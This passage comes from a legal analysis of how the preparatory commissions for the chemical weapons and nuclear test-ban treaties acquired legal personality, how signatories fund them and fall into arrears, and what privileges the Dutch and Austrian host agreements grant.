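All three theories lead to the same result for the Paris text. The founders implied personality when they listed the headquarters agreement among the commission's tasks, and the commission existed, had organs and concluded the agreement. The theories would give different results if the founders had expressly refused personality, because a will theorist would have to accept the refusal and Seyersted would not. The New York resolution is explicit about personality. According to Reinisch, founders rarely made this will explicit before the 1990s, so the difference between the two resolutions also reflects a change in drafting habits.

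Ignaz Seidl-Hohenveldern set a stricter test, which Higgins reproduces. The members must have created the body for activities that would count as governmental if a single state carried them out, and must have enabled it to hold its own rights and duties. The body must also have an organ that does not take instructions from any single member. Preparing to verify an arms treaty is plainly a governmental activity, and both commissions had a plenary in which no single state could give orders. Higgins found the requirement of governmental activity controversial, and the Court of Appeal did not apply it in the tin case, but the commissions would pass the test even with that requirement.

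In 2012 the International Court of Justice considered the Global Mechanism, a body without legal personality that states had set up under the UN convention against desertification. The Mechanism had no power to conclude contracts or agreements and had never tried to. It needed an organization to house it, and it employed staff on behalf of its host, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By comparison, the chemical weapons commission had its own employees, trainees and equipment.

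The comparison with the UN is limited because neither commission has anything like the Security Council's power to bind members, which was part of the Court's reasoning in 1949. However, the ILC concluded from later opinions, in its commentary, that the Court takes "a liberal view" of how organizations acquire personality, and found no stringent requirements.

Legal personality does not give an organization unlimited powers. In its 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization's request about nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that states give an organization powers whose limits depend on the common interests they have entrusted to it. The test-ban commission may be a legal person and still have no authority to rule on whether a state has broken the ban.

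The Court also held in 1949 that the UN's personality was "objective", meaning that it had effect even for states outside the organization. It based this on the UN's creation by fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community". The rule matters to the test-ban commission because India, Pakistan and North Korea are not members. James Crawford thought that the rule applies to all international organizations, and that practice had confirmed this. Henry Schermers and Niels Blokker limit it to organizations of a universal character, so a closed group of states could not rely on it. The Soviet Union, for instance, long refused to recognize the European Economic Community. A commission with 188 members that any state can join should meet even the narrower test, but an interim AI verification body with a dozen founders that other states cannot join might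 not.

Reasoning from a body's functions shows that it exists in law, but not what its members owe it. One can infer from the test-ban commission's tasks that it can conclude agreements in its own name, which the United States could hardly deny, but not that the United States has to pay a share of the budget. Any such duty has to come from the resolution, read as an agreement. The two explanations therefore work best together, with the agreement as the source of the members' duties and the functions as the guide to how much personality the founders conferred.

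### Recognition and practice

If enough states and organizations treat a body as a legal person, the dispute about its founding text may stop mattering in practice. States and organizations have often treated the test-ban commission this way.

On 6 December 1999 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement with the commission. The resolution, *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Preparatory Commission* (UN General Assembly, 2000), calls the commission a body "which has the status of an international organization". The phrase appears in the preamble, among the facts the Assembly noted, so it describes the commission's status rather than granting it.

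The commission approved the agreement on 5 May 2000, Kofi Annan signed it for the UN and Wolfgang Hoffmann for the commission on 26 May, and the Assembly approved it on 15 June. Approval by both sides brought it into force. In Article I of the text annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship* (2000), the UN recognizes that the commission, "by virtue of the Resolution, has standing as an international organization". The rest of the clause repeats paragraph 7 of the New York Resolution nearly word for word. Other articles treat the two as separate organizations that deal with each other directly. Each may attend the other's meetings without a vote and propose items for the other's agenda, and either may register the agreement with the UN.

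The commission has also concluded agreements with other organizations. CTBTO lists several, including the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Development Programme, the European weather forecasting centre, the oceanographic commission of UNESCO, the Association of Caribbean States and the agency that oversees the ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America. It also has agreements with host states about monitoring stations. Some of the agreements with organizations may be modest working arrangements, and a promise to share weather data is weaker evidence of legal personality than a treaty with a government. Together, though, the agreements show that very different institutions accept that the commission can make agreements in its own name.

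The record of the chemical weapons commission is thinner. It consists mainly of the headquarters agreement and the Transfer Protocol.

Recognition is good evidence of personality, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is the source. First, Austria concluded an agreement with the test-ban commission before the secretariat opened in March 1997, more than two years before the General Assembly described the commission's status. If personality came only from accumulated practice, the commission would have had none when it concluded its first agreement. Second, in the UN agreement, the UN recognized a status that already existed by virtue of the resolution, rather than conferring one or accepting the commission for its own purposes. Reinisch likewise regards recognition as "supporting evidence".

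A signatory that never ratifies, but has sent delegates, voted on budgets and hosted stations for decades, would find it hard to argue that the commission does not exist. This reasoning has little force against a signatory that has stayed away from the beginning.

UN recognition also did not give the commission every advantage that organizations have. Under Article IX, its officials may use the UN's travel document, the laissez-passer, but only where the state concerned accepts it in the instruments that define the commission's privileges and immunities.

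The ILC has also kept personality and immunity apart. On 29 May 2026 it provisionally adopted, on first reading, its guidelines on disputes involving international organizations, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, described the debates on immunity, in which the committee settled on wording under which states are to respect the immunity of international organizations. The committee left to the commentary the concern that some organizations enjoy immunity and others do not, and the question of whether customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of states' practice, provides any immunity at all. A commission with proven legal personality would therefore be unwise to assume that it cannot be sued.

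The guidelines would also require a commission with immunity to try to settle its disputes with private parties and to provide appropriate ways of doing so. The committee did not mean this to guarantee that every dispute would be settled. An unpaid builder in Vienna or The Hague could then expect the commission to offer arbitration, for instance, even if he could not sue it in the local courts.

### Parliaments, depositaries and consensus

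Governments created both commissions, with budgets and staff, before most legislatures had voted on the treaties concerned. Critics can object that this bypasses parliaments, but the objection is weak in international law. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention does not require ratification, and under Article 46 a state can rely on a breach of its own constitutional rules only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. The 2021 guide applies the same principle to provisional application. A state that needs parliamentary approval can also seek it for the resolution alone, as the Irish motion shows.

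The objection is stronger in domestic law. In countries such as the United Kingdom, courts do not apply a treaty until legislation gives effect to it, and in the tin case the English judges had to work from the legislation that gave the council its capacities. A resolution can therefore create a legal person in international law that a national court cannot recognize, or whose immunities it cannot apply. Parliaments also vote on funding, so a government can be bound internationally to pay and still fail to obtain the money at home.

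Another objection is that the resolutions have no depositary of their own. Nobody holds an official list of the states that accepted them, and a state that wanted to make a reservation or withdraw would not know where to send notice. However, the Vienna Convention does not require a depositary for a treaty to be valid, and in practice the test-ban commission relies on the test-ban treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General. Article VII of the relationship agreement requires him to send the commission copies of the communications he receives in that role. This works for membership, but a state that objects only to the resolution still has no procedure to follow.

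The most serious of these objections concerns the reliance on consensus. Consensus in Paris meant only that nobody formally objected. A delegate may keep silent for many reasons, and some delegates may have lacked the authority to commit their governments. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention, a foreign minister can bind the state without special authorization, but accreditation to a conference only allows a delegate to adopt the text of a treaty. In the Bahrain and Qatar case, by contrast, ministers had signed the minutes.

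One reply is that, under the ILC's 2021 guide, a conference resolution can record a binding agreement on provisional application, and it is hard to see why it could not also found a commission. Another is that governments confirmed the resolutions by their later conduct. Article 8 lets a state confirm an act that its representative had no authority to perform, and governments did so when they appointed representatives to the commissions and paid their contributions, whatever their delegates' credentials allowed when the resolutions were adopted. They have been doing this for the test-ban commission for almost thirty years. A new body would have no such record, so its founders would do better to have ministers sign the resolution or to ask each state to accept it in writing.

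## Who pays for a commission, and are signatories bound to pay?

Governments that pay their share of a commission's budget help to confirm that it exists. Paragraph 5 of each founding resolution requires all signatory states to pay the commission's costs, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Each state owes an assessed contribution, a share of the budget set by a scale. States and others may add gifts, and the host state may lend premises free of charge.

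### How the scale works

Both commissions adopted the scale the UN uses for its own budget. The General Assembly revises that scale every three years, and the test-ban commission approves its own adjusted version every year, according to CTBTO. In GZERO Media's *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”* (2026), a former member of the UN committee that works out the shares says they depend largely on each country's part of the world economy and its ability to pay.

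The shares of all UN members add up to 100 per cent, but some members never sign a given treaty. If the signatories' UN shares total 80 per cent and their commission has a budget of 10 million, charging each state only its UN share would raise 8 million. The commission therefore divides each state's UN share by the signatories' total. A state with a 2 per cent UN share pays 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5 per cent of the budget, which is 250,000 instead of 200,000.

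The resolutions also adjust the scale for the date of signature. If the same state signed mid-year, it would owe about half, or 125,000. Lesotho signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1994, too late for the secretariat to rework the scale, so it received a separate part-year assessment. OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* lists this case and other small adjustments. After Czechoslovakia split, the commission moved 0.05 percentage points of the budget from Slovakia to the Czech Republic. It also found that it had charged Kyrgyzstan 0.01 per cent instead of the correct 0.06.

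The adjustment spreads the cost of absent states over the others, but it does not reduce reliance on the largest contributors. According to GZERO Media, the United States now bears 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 per cent. Both have signed the test-ban treaty, so its commission depends on them for more than two fifths of its dues, although neither has ratified the treaty.

### What the chemical weapons commission collected

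On 12 February 1993, the last day of its first session, the chemical weapons commission approved $1.8 million for its first three months and asked members to pay within 30 days. In April it approved $8.84 million for the whole year, after the executive secretary reported a calculation error in the draft.

From 1994 the OPCW Preparatory Commission assessed its members in guilders and kept a separate budget for each phase of its work. Part I covered the standing secretariat, and Part II covered the mobilization after the 65th ratification. The commission's *Final Report* (1997) gives the budgets and the amounts members still owed on 15 April 1997, two weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

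| Budget | Amount (million guilders) | Members in arrears, of 162 | Sum owed | Share of budget owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 15.7 | 51 | 202,463 dollars | about 2% |
| 1994 Part I | 34.4 | 68 | 1.05 million guilders | 3% |
| 1995 Part I | 27.3 | 77 | 0.84 million guilders | 3% |
| 1996 Part I | 24.9 | 85 | 1.07 million guilders | 4% |
| 1996 Part II | 30.4 | 97 | 11.25 million guilders | 37% |
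| 1997 Part I | 13.2 | 116 | 4.19 million guilders | 32% |

The five regular budgets total 115.5 million guilders. The 1997 budget is small because it covers only the months up to entry into force and one month after.

Most of the overdue contributions arrived, though slowly. In July 1994 the commission complained that nearly half its members had not paid for 1993. Three years later 51 still had not, but they owed only about 2 per cent of the 1993 budget, an average of about 4,000 dollars each. The total was small despite the number of debtors because the scale of contributions charged many states very little.

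Members were slow to pay the second budget, Part II. No finance ministry could have planned for the date of the 65th ratification, and 97 members still owed more than a third of the money five and a half months after it. Some of that was surely ordinary delay, since the shortfall on the 1997 bill was almost the same. But the commission needed the Part II money before the convention took effect, so late payments were of little use. A founder who copies this design should expect the emergency budget to come in slowly, and should hold a reserve. The commission had a capital advance from its members for such purposes, but Part II was too large for such an advance to cover.

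### The firmer text of 1996

The New York drafters kept the scale and, in paragraph 5(c), expressly included the capital and operating costs of the monitoring network among the costs that members must fund. Without that provision, a member could have argued that it had to help pay for an office in Vienna but not for a seismic station in Antarctica that would belong to a future organization. The paragraph also applies the test-ban treaty's funding rules to the commission, adjusted for the differences between the commission and the future organization, and requires the commission to write procedures for any gap.

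Under paragraph 5(b), a state that has not paid in full within 365 days of receiving the request "shall have no vote in the Commission" until it pays. The commission may waive this if the cause is beyond the state's control, which might include an earthquake or a collapse of the banking system. A parliament's refusal to approve the money would probably not qualify, because the parliament is part of the state.

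It is unclear how much losing its vote matters to a state in arrears, because the commission is supposed to decide by consensus. The resolution does not settle whether a state without a vote may still object and so prevent consensus. If it may, the other members can still put the decision to a vote, in which the debtor cannot take part. The sanction therefore removes a state's last means of blocking a decision only if the other members are willing to vote. Bodies that value consensus are often reluctant to do so, especially against their largest contributor.

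### The test-ban commission's money in 2025 and 2026

The commission's 2026 budget is 80.6 million dollars plus 58.7 million euros. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that it budgets in two currencies to limit its exposure to exchange rates. At the budget's exchange rate of one to one, the total is 139.3 million dollars, the same as in 2025. Diplomats call this zero nominal growth, but it is a cut after inflation. In a November statement, the EU (2025) agreed with the executive secretary that the freeze would have consequences for the upkeep of the monitoring network, parts of which are past their expected service life.

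Members also paid a smaller share of what they owed. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected 84.3 per cent of that year's dollar assessments and 83.5 per cent of its euro assessments, down from 95.4 and 93.4 per cent a year before. About 22 million dollars was unpaid at the budget exchange rate.

CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 states that had paid in full by 31 December 2025 and 20 that had paid in part. The other 63 of the 187 members had paid nothing. The commission publishes names without amounts, but the largest debtor is presumably the United States, which had paid in part, since China, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia had all paid in full. If the American share is close to the country's 22 per cent of the UN scale, it would be about 30 million dollars.

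A later edition of CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's assessment in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part. The United States had paid nothing towards it. August is early to judge, because China and Russia had paid everything they owed by the previous December and may be paying in instalments.

Unpaid dues are now affecting planning for next year's work. In May the EU (2026) noted that collection had improved slightly since December and asked the secretariat for contingency plans in case dues remained unpaid. At the June session, the EU (2026) reported that members had not agreed the 2027 budget, and in August it backed a revised version from July.

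The commission ended the 2022–2023 budget period with a cash surplus of 26.1 million dollars. Members gave up their claim to 12.4 million of it, most of which went to the monitoring network. The surplus came from years when nearly everyone paid, and the commission could not repeat it if a fifth of the money stopped coming.

### Is an assessment a debt?

Signatories are probably legally bound to pay. Under the New York text, the costs "shall be met" by all signatories, and paragraph 5(b) refers to "financial obligations" that a state has or has not "discharged". It also penalizes non-payment, which states do not usually do when contributions are voluntary. The same paragraph mentions voluntary contributions separately, which would make no sense if assessed ones were also voluntary. If the resolution is a binding agreement, as its wording suggests, a state that signs the treaty and so becomes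 a member owes its share. The EU takes this position, and in November 2025 and June 2026 it called on all states to honour their "legal obligations" by paying on time and in full.

The International Court of Justice reached a comparable result for the UN in 1962. France and the Soviet Union had refused to pay for peacekeeping operations they opposed, and the Court advised that the costs were expenses of the organization, which the Charter requires members to bear as the General Assembly apportions them. On that reasoning, a member cannot refuse to pay for parts of the budget it opposes. The comparison is imperfect because every UN member has ratified the Charter, while the duty to pay a commission comes from a resolution and a signature.

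A government that had not yet paid could try to avoid contributing by denying that it had ever accepted the resolution. Two states tested this with the chemical weapons commission in The Hague. In March 1993 Viet Nam told the commission that it did not intend to take part in the work and so would not contribute, and by September Lithuania had sent a similar note. The executive secretary asked for a ruling, and in March 1994 he circulated a paper on members' obligation to contribute. Both states were still on the commission's list of 162 members in April 1997, so staying away had not ended their membership. Other governments took part but disputed the scale of contributions. Two delegations restated their positions on it in April 1993, and at least one entered a reservation when the commission approved a new scale that October.

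Under the Paris text the commission could do little about unpaid contributions, since it had no power to suspend a member's vote. Even a commission with that power cannot take a member to court without the member's consent. A supplier in Vienna cannot collect from the members either, if the English judges in the International Tin Council case were right that states are not liable for an organization's debts. That would leave the commission, which depends on its members, as their only creditor.

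The weak legal basis of a resolution does not fully explain unpaid contributions, because states also fail to pay under treaties in force. The OPCW's treaty obliges its parties to pay, yet in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its 91 million dollar budget, had used up a reserve of 8 million euros and planned to pause operations in December, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The United States had paid 20 per cent of its 17 million euro share by October. The UN says the United States also owes it about 4 billion dollars under the Charter. A binding text gives a commission a claim it can repeat every year and keep in its books, and gives a willing foreign ministry an argument to use with its treasury, but it does not bring in money from a government that has decided not to pay.

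### How the United States pays

Congress has usually funded the American contribution through the annual foreign operations act, under a heading for non-proliferation, counter-terrorism and demining programmes. It funds assessed UN dues through a separate account for international organizations. The choice of account is a domestic budgeting matter and cannot reduce what the United States owes internationally, but it makes the contribution look like aid, which Congress can cut at will.

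The United States has also chosen which parts of the commission's work to fund. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration stopped funding preparations for on-site inspections but continued to support the monitoring stations, whose data American agencies use. In December 2017 Congress made a similar distinction in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2018. Congress restricted American funding for the commission, except for the International Monitoring System, and declared that a 2016 Security Council resolution supporting the test ban imposed no obligation on the United States.

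Paragraph 5 does not let members choose which programmes to fund. It charges each member a share of "the costs of the Commission and its activities", and the resolution makes on-site inspection one of those activities. A member that withholds its share of one programme is therefore in arrears, and after a year it loses its vote. If the United States did not settle the rest of its 2025 assessment within 365 days of the request, it has already lost its vote, unless the commission granted a waiver. The signatories could have let each state fund only the programmes it liked, but the commission would then have had good American monitoring stations and hardly any inspectors.

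The executive's statements in 2026 have been mixed. The State Department has described two international non-proliferation agencies as directly advancing American security, but Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, reported in October that both faced limits on their funding. The administration has been blunter towards the UN. It said in April that it would not release the billions it owed unless the UN cut costs and acted against Chinese influence, and in August it notified Congress that it would pay 725 million dollars. For the test-ban commission, the payment lists are the better evidence. The United States has not abandoned the commission altogether, since it was among the 13 states that made voluntary contributions in 2025, in cash or in kind.

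### When a state withdraws or stops cooperating

Russia still owes its dues although it revoked its ratification in 2023, because the duty to pay, like membership, follows from signature. It paid its 2025 assessment in full and by August 2026 had paid part of the next one. Ratification is a poor predictor of which states pay. Of the five listed states that have signed but never ratified, China, Egypt and Israel paid in full for 2025, the United States paid in part, and Iran did not appear among the states that had paid in full or in part.

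Withdrawing a signature would raise a harder question, because the resolution has no clause on leaving. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory may make clear that it does not intend to become a party, which releases it from the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It may also cease to be a member of the commission, depending on how one reads "all States which sign the Treaty". A government could argue that it is no longer such a state, and the commission could answer that the state did sign and that leaving the commission, which rests on a separate agreement, requires separate notice. If the twelve months' notice in Article 56 applies, the state would probably owe one more annual assessment. Sums already due would remain due on either reading, since under Article 70 the end of a treaty does not cancel obligations that arose while it was in force.

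When a member leaves, the other members' bills rise, whereas a member that stays but stops paying leaves the commission short of money. Suppose again that the signatories account for 80 per cent of the UN scale, and that the largest of them, at 22 per cent, leaves. The remaining states account for 58 per cent, so a state at 1 per cent of the UN scale now pays 1 ÷ 58 of the budget, or 1.72 per cent, up from 1.25 per cent. The commission still gets its 10 million, though the remaining members might well respond to their higher bills by cutting the budget. If the large state stays and does not pay, nobody else's bill rises and the commission is 2.75 million short.

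Neither resolution penalizes a state that pays but refuses to cooperate in other ways. A member could stop sending delegates or shut off its monitoring stations and still keep its vote, as long as its dues were up to date.

### Financial regulations, audits and gifts

States are more willing to pay a body whose accounts they can check. Paragraph 8(d) of the New York Resolution requires regulations on financial control, periodic statements and an independent audit, and the audited accounts must go to the full membership every year for formal acceptance. The secretariat now works under CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* (2022). According to VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024), an internal audit section operates under a charter that the commission reviews at least every three years. The members choose an outside auditor by competition, and they appointed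 the Auditor-General of Kenya for 2026 and 2027. In May 2026 the EU noted that management had agreed with all the new recommendations in the auditor's report on the 2025 accounts.

The chemical weapons commission had the same arrangements on a smaller scale. It appointed an auditor from Pakistan in December 1993, eleven months after its founding, and members received his first report, on the 1993 accounts, in September 1994. That month the executive secretary also had to ask for retroactive approval because he had exceeded the budget for computers, stationery and unallocated services. The overspending was minor, but the request shows that the budget limits applied.

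Gifts need a different safeguard, because donors may want something in return. The chemical weapons commission put them into trust funds, each with a stated purpose. Finland paid for work on a database of chemical analyses, the Netherlands and Ireland supported the training of national authorities, and Harvard University gave 15,400 guilders for regional seminars. The trust funds in guilders totalled about 640,000, including fees from participants, which was less than half a per cent of what the commission budgeted. Britain added 60,000 pounds for training, but gifts of this size were too small to give any donor much influence.

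Voluntary contributions matter more in Vienna. The EU has given the test-ban commission over 36 million euros since 2006, for purposes that include support for auxiliary seismic stations and training for experts from developing countries. Unless the donor agrees, money given for a stated purpose cannot make up for missing dues by covering other expenses, such as the salaries of the staff who run the data centre. A government may also prefer voluntary contributions to assessed ones, because it decides how they are used and can stop them without falling into arrears. The New York drafters' appendix lists, among the rules still to be written, guidelines for recognizing a "credit against assessed contributions if agreed", so that a state's spending on the monitoring system could count towards its dues.

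## What does the host state grant?

Only the host state can protect a commission from taxation and seizure of its property. The Netherlands and Austria each accepted a general duty to provide this protection in the founding resolution of the commission it hosted, then set out the details in an agreement with that commission.

### The duty in the resolutions

In paragraph 18 of the Conference on Disarmament's August 1992 draft of the Paris text, the host country "undertakes" to accord the commission, its staff and the signatories' delegates the legal status, privileges and immunities they need to work independently. Under the New York Resolution, these "shall be accorded". Both phrases express an obligation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice read "undertake" in the Genocide Convention as accepting a duty, not merely stating an aim. The host states, the Netherlands and Austria, were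 themselves signatories and members of the commissions. If each resolution is a binding agreement, the host is obliged to protect the commission, just as the members are obliged to pay.

The duty is vague, however, because a customs officer cannot tell from the word "necessary" whether to charge import duty on laboratory glass. The Paris text narrows the question by adding "as outlined in Annex 1", but the annex uses weaker language than the paragraph. Under the annex, the Dutch government "is prepared to grant" certain privileges, which a later agreement is to set out in detail. In January 1993 the Netherlands therefore owed the commission effective protection and serious negotiations on an agreement, but a new employee could hardly have claimed a particular tax exemption.

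The New York Resolution has no annexes, so Austria promised the preparatory commission the necessary status without committing itself on staff ranks, taxes or premises. The signatories may have been comfortable with this because Austria had hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1957 and Austria's usual terms were well known.

Paragraph 13 of the Paris text also required the commission to negotiate the headquarters agreement of the future OPCW, following the criteria in Annex 2. The Netherlands therefore concluded two agreements, one with the commission in 1993 and one with the OPCW in 1997.

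### The Dutch offer

The third annex lists what the Netherlands and the city of The Hague promised when they bid for the seat. It draws on a bid book of 18 May 1992 and on statements that the acting mayor and a laboratory's programme director made to the negotiators in Geneva on 2 June.

Delegates living in The Hague were to have privileges similar to those of embassy diplomats of comparable rank. For delegates who came only for meetings, the Dutch offered the protections in Article V of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies, the 1947 treaty that sets the standard terms for UN agencies such as the World Health Organization. Article V protects visiting delegates from arrest, and from lawsuits over what they say or do in their official role, while they are at the meeting or travelling to and from it.

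The OPCW's headquarters agreement used the same treaty as its standard, and under Annex 1 the commission's staff would receive treatment similar to that of the OPCW's staff. Their privileges under the offer depended on rank. Officials at grade P-5 and above on the UN pay scale, roughly section heads and their superiors, would receive full diplomatic privileges. The others would have immunity only for official acts, and it would not protect anyone against a claim over a car accident. Their official papers would be inviolable and their salaries free of Dutch income tax. Foreign staff would need no work permit and could bring in their furniture duty-free.

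The P-5 rule was more generous than the 1947 convention, although the Dutch described it as conforming. The convention gives diplomatic status only to an agency's head, but host states have often extended it to senior officials.

The commission also received an office building of 3,300 square metres near the Peace Palace, for up to five years. The Netherlands and the city paid the rent, maintenance, energy and fitting-out. The annex also provides for furniture, a telephone switchboard, ten fax machines and a conference room for about 170 delegations. The Prins Maurits Laboratory, a Dutch research institute, offered free access to its chemical database and free training for 100 to 150 future inspectors, mainly from developing countries.

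For the OPCW itself, the hosts planned a tower of up to 18,000 square metres beside the central station. They would pay the rent for three years, after which the OPCW could lease the space at a guaranteed 250 dollars per square metre. The offer required the OPCW to stay in The Hague throughout its existence.

According to the OPCW Preparatory Commission, the secretariat used the free building almost from the start, so the Dutch kept this part of their promise well before any agreement was in force. The building held at most 200 people, which helps explain why the commission later sublet more space. The commission also paid 250,000 guilders towards renovating the conference hall and about 1.3 million to fit out a leased laboratory. It rejected the site by the station for security reasons and in December 1994 accepted one next to the congress centre.

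The five years would have run out in early 1998, so they covered the commission until it closed in May 1997. A commission that lasted as long as the one in Vienna would have had to negotiate new terms or pay rent.

### From the offer to an agreement

The terms for staff in the commission's own 1993 agreement should be close to those in the OPCW agreement, because Annex 1 linked the two. The commission's legal and administrative experts also negotiated the OPCW agreement. OPCW (1997) reproduces the full text its conference approved on 14 May 1997, which shows in detail how the Dutch turned their offer into law for a verification body. The terms for the organization itself may differ more, since the commission was preparing for inspections and the OPCW was to carry them out.

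| Subject | 1947 convention | Dutch offer of 1992 | OPCW agreement of 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in local law | To contract, own property and sue | 1947 convention as yardstick | "Full legal personality", including the same three |
| Premises and archives | Inviolable | 1947 convention as yardstick | Inviolable, and samples too; the OPCW's own rules apply in the building |
| Lawsuits against the body | Immune unless it waives | 1947 convention as yardstick | Immune for official activities, with exceptions for vehicle accidents, death and injury |
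| Enforcement against its property | Never, even after a waiver | 1947 convention as yardstick | The same |
| Tax on the body | No direct taxes | 1947 convention as yardstick | No direct taxes, and relief from listed Dutch taxes |
| Senior staff | Diplomatic status for the head only | Diplomatic status from P-5 | Diplomatic status from P-5 |
| Other staff | Immune for official acts | The same, except for vehicle accidents | Status of an embassy's administrative staff, with limits |
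| Disputes with the host | Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice | Not covered | Three arbitrators |

Article 2 gives the OPCW full legal personality and does not limit it to what is "necessary" for the organization's functions, so a Dutch landlord or bank does not have to consider whether a contract serves those functions.

Under Article 7 the headquarters are inviolable and under the OPCW's control. Officials may enter only with the director-general's permission, but in a fire they may presume he has given it if they cannot reach him in time. The OPCW may make its own regulations for the building, which override conflicting Dutch law. If the government thinks a regulation goes too far, it can go to arbitration, but the regulation applies until the arbitrators decide. In return, the director-general must not let the building become a refuge for people avoiding arrest.

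The definition of headquarters also covers rented and borrowed rooms, which matters because the commission moved between offices, a laboratory and a congress hall. Article 5 also makes archives (including computer data) and samples inviolable wherever they are. The 1947 convention does not mention samples, because UN agencies do not usually collect evidence from chemical plants.

Under Articles 4 and 26 of the agreement, an unpaid builder cannot sue the OPCW in a Dutch court over its official activities, but the OPCW must provide another suitable way of settling contract disputes. The agreement does not specify one, so the builder would benefit from an arbitration clause in his contract.

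A cyclist knocked down by an OPCW car may sue if insurance does not cover her losses, and relatives may sue over a death that the OPCW or its officials caused in the Netherlands. These exceptions make the organization's immunity narrower than under the 1947 convention. But a successful claimant cannot have the organization's property seized, because the protection against seizure has no exception for accidents and a waiver of immunity never extends to enforcement.

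The tax article exempts the OPCW from the Dutch taxes it lists. The OPCW can reclaim value-added tax on recurring purchases and on any invoice above 500 guilders, a threshold set in a separate arrangement attached to the agreement. The arrangement also entitles the OPCW to any better terms that the Netherlands later grants to another intergovernmental organization.

Article 18 largely follows the offer on staff. The director-general and deputies have the same status as ambassadors, and officials of grade P-5 and above have the same status as diplomats. Officials of grade P-4 and below have the status of an embassy's administrative and technical staff. This is better than the offer, but they can be prosecuted for private conduct. Officials keep their immunity for official acts after they leave. Dutch citizens and permanent residents have only a reduced set of protections, including immunity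 for official acts and the tax exemption on their salaries.

Inspectors on mission may enter and leave the country with their equipment and samples and have priority at customs, but Dutch safety rules still apply to the transport of toxic chemicals. Experts who are not employees, such as members of advisory committees, have immunity from arrest and immunity for their official acts, as far as their work requires it.

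These immunities protect the organization's work, and Article 24 provides that they do not exist for anyone's personal benefit. The director-general has the right and duty to waive an official's immunity if it would impede justice and the OPCW can waive it without harming its interests. The executive council decides whether to waive the director-general's own immunity. If the Netherlands suspects abuse and talks with the director-general fail, it can take the matter to arbitration. The president of the International Court of Justice can appoint missing arbitrators, so neither side can block a case by refusing to name one.

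The agreement ends only by mutual consent, so the Dutch government could not cancel it in response to an inspection it disliked. It also applies whether or not the Netherlands has diplomatic relations with a delegate's state. Without that rule, a host could exclude another member from meetings by breaking off relations.

### The agreement with Austria

The test-ban commission's 1997 agreement with Austria covers the same main subjects and is one of a series of Austrian agreements going back to the IAEA's headquarters agreement of 1957. The IAEA agreement recognizes the agency's legal capacity, places its headquarters under the agency's control and makes them inviolable, exempts the agency and its salaries from tax, and gives officials at P-5 and above diplomatic treatment.

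The IAEA agreement was modelled partly on the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States about its New York headquarters, and so, directly or indirectly, was the Dutch one. All three agreements provide that the organization's own regulations prevail inside its building and that the host will help with public services, including clearing snow from the streets. OPCW describes its agreement as standard provisions plus a small number that reflect its own work. The Dutch text differs from the IAEA's mainly in limiting the organization's immunity. The IAEA can be sued only if it waives its immunity, with no automatic exception for people injured by its cars.

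The New York Resolution had already settled the standing of Austria's preparatory commission when Austria negotiated with it. The Dutch had only the shorter Paris formula, but the UN Treaty Series prints their agreement as a treaty with the commission in its own name (United Nations, *No. 41206. Netherlands and Preparatory Commission*, 2011). Publication does not confer legal personality, but it is further evidence of it.

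### A year without an agreement

The chemical weapons commission first met on 8 February 1993. It signed its headquarters agreement on 8 December, and the agreement took effect on 23 February 1994. Both agreement dates come from *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the Preparatory Commission*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The entry lists neither provisional application nor retroactive effect, so the commission worked in The Hague for 380 days without a headquarters agreement in force. During that time it hired staff, adopted budgets and moved into its building. Its sixth session, in April 1994, was the first held with the agreement in force.

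Delegates who also served at their countries' embassies were already immune under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The commission and its secretariat's staff had no such status. If a dismissed employee had sued in the summer of 1993, the outcome would have depended on whether international law gave the commission immunity without an agreement.

The Dutch Supreme Court answered a similar question on 20 December 1985, in *Spaans v. Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. Iran and the United States had set up the tribunal in 1981 to decide claims arising from the break in their relations, and it sat in The Hague. The Netherlands was not a party to the agreement that created the tribunal and had not yet concluded a headquarters agreement with it. Spaans, a translator whom the tribunal had dismissed, sued it in a Dutch court.

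The Supreme Court held that an international organization has immunity under unwritten international law, even without a treaty. The host state's courts in principle have no jurisdiction over disputes immediately connected with the organization's tasks, and the Supreme Court found that this was such a dispute. Spaans then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which declared his application inadmissible in 1988.

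The court could apply an unwritten rule, without an agreement or special act, because a Dutch statute makes the jurisdiction of Dutch courts and the enforcement of their judgments subject to the exceptions that international law recognizes. A judge who accepted immunity for the tribunal would have found it hard to refuse it to the commission, because the Netherlands was a member of the commission and had expressly undertaken to grant it immunity, whereas two other states had founded the tribunal.

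The ruling would still have left several risks. The test depends on a connection with the organization's tasks, so a court could have treated a translator's dismissal and a caterer's unpaid bill differently. Immunity from jurisdiction also does not exempt anyone from tax or customs duty, provide a residence permit or give a P-5 official diplomatic status. A ministry can grant some of these things as a matter of policy, and the Dutch had good reason to do so, but policy gives a person a weaker claim than a treaty provision does. The ruling is also Dutch, so a commission elsewhere could not assume that local courts would read customary law the same way.

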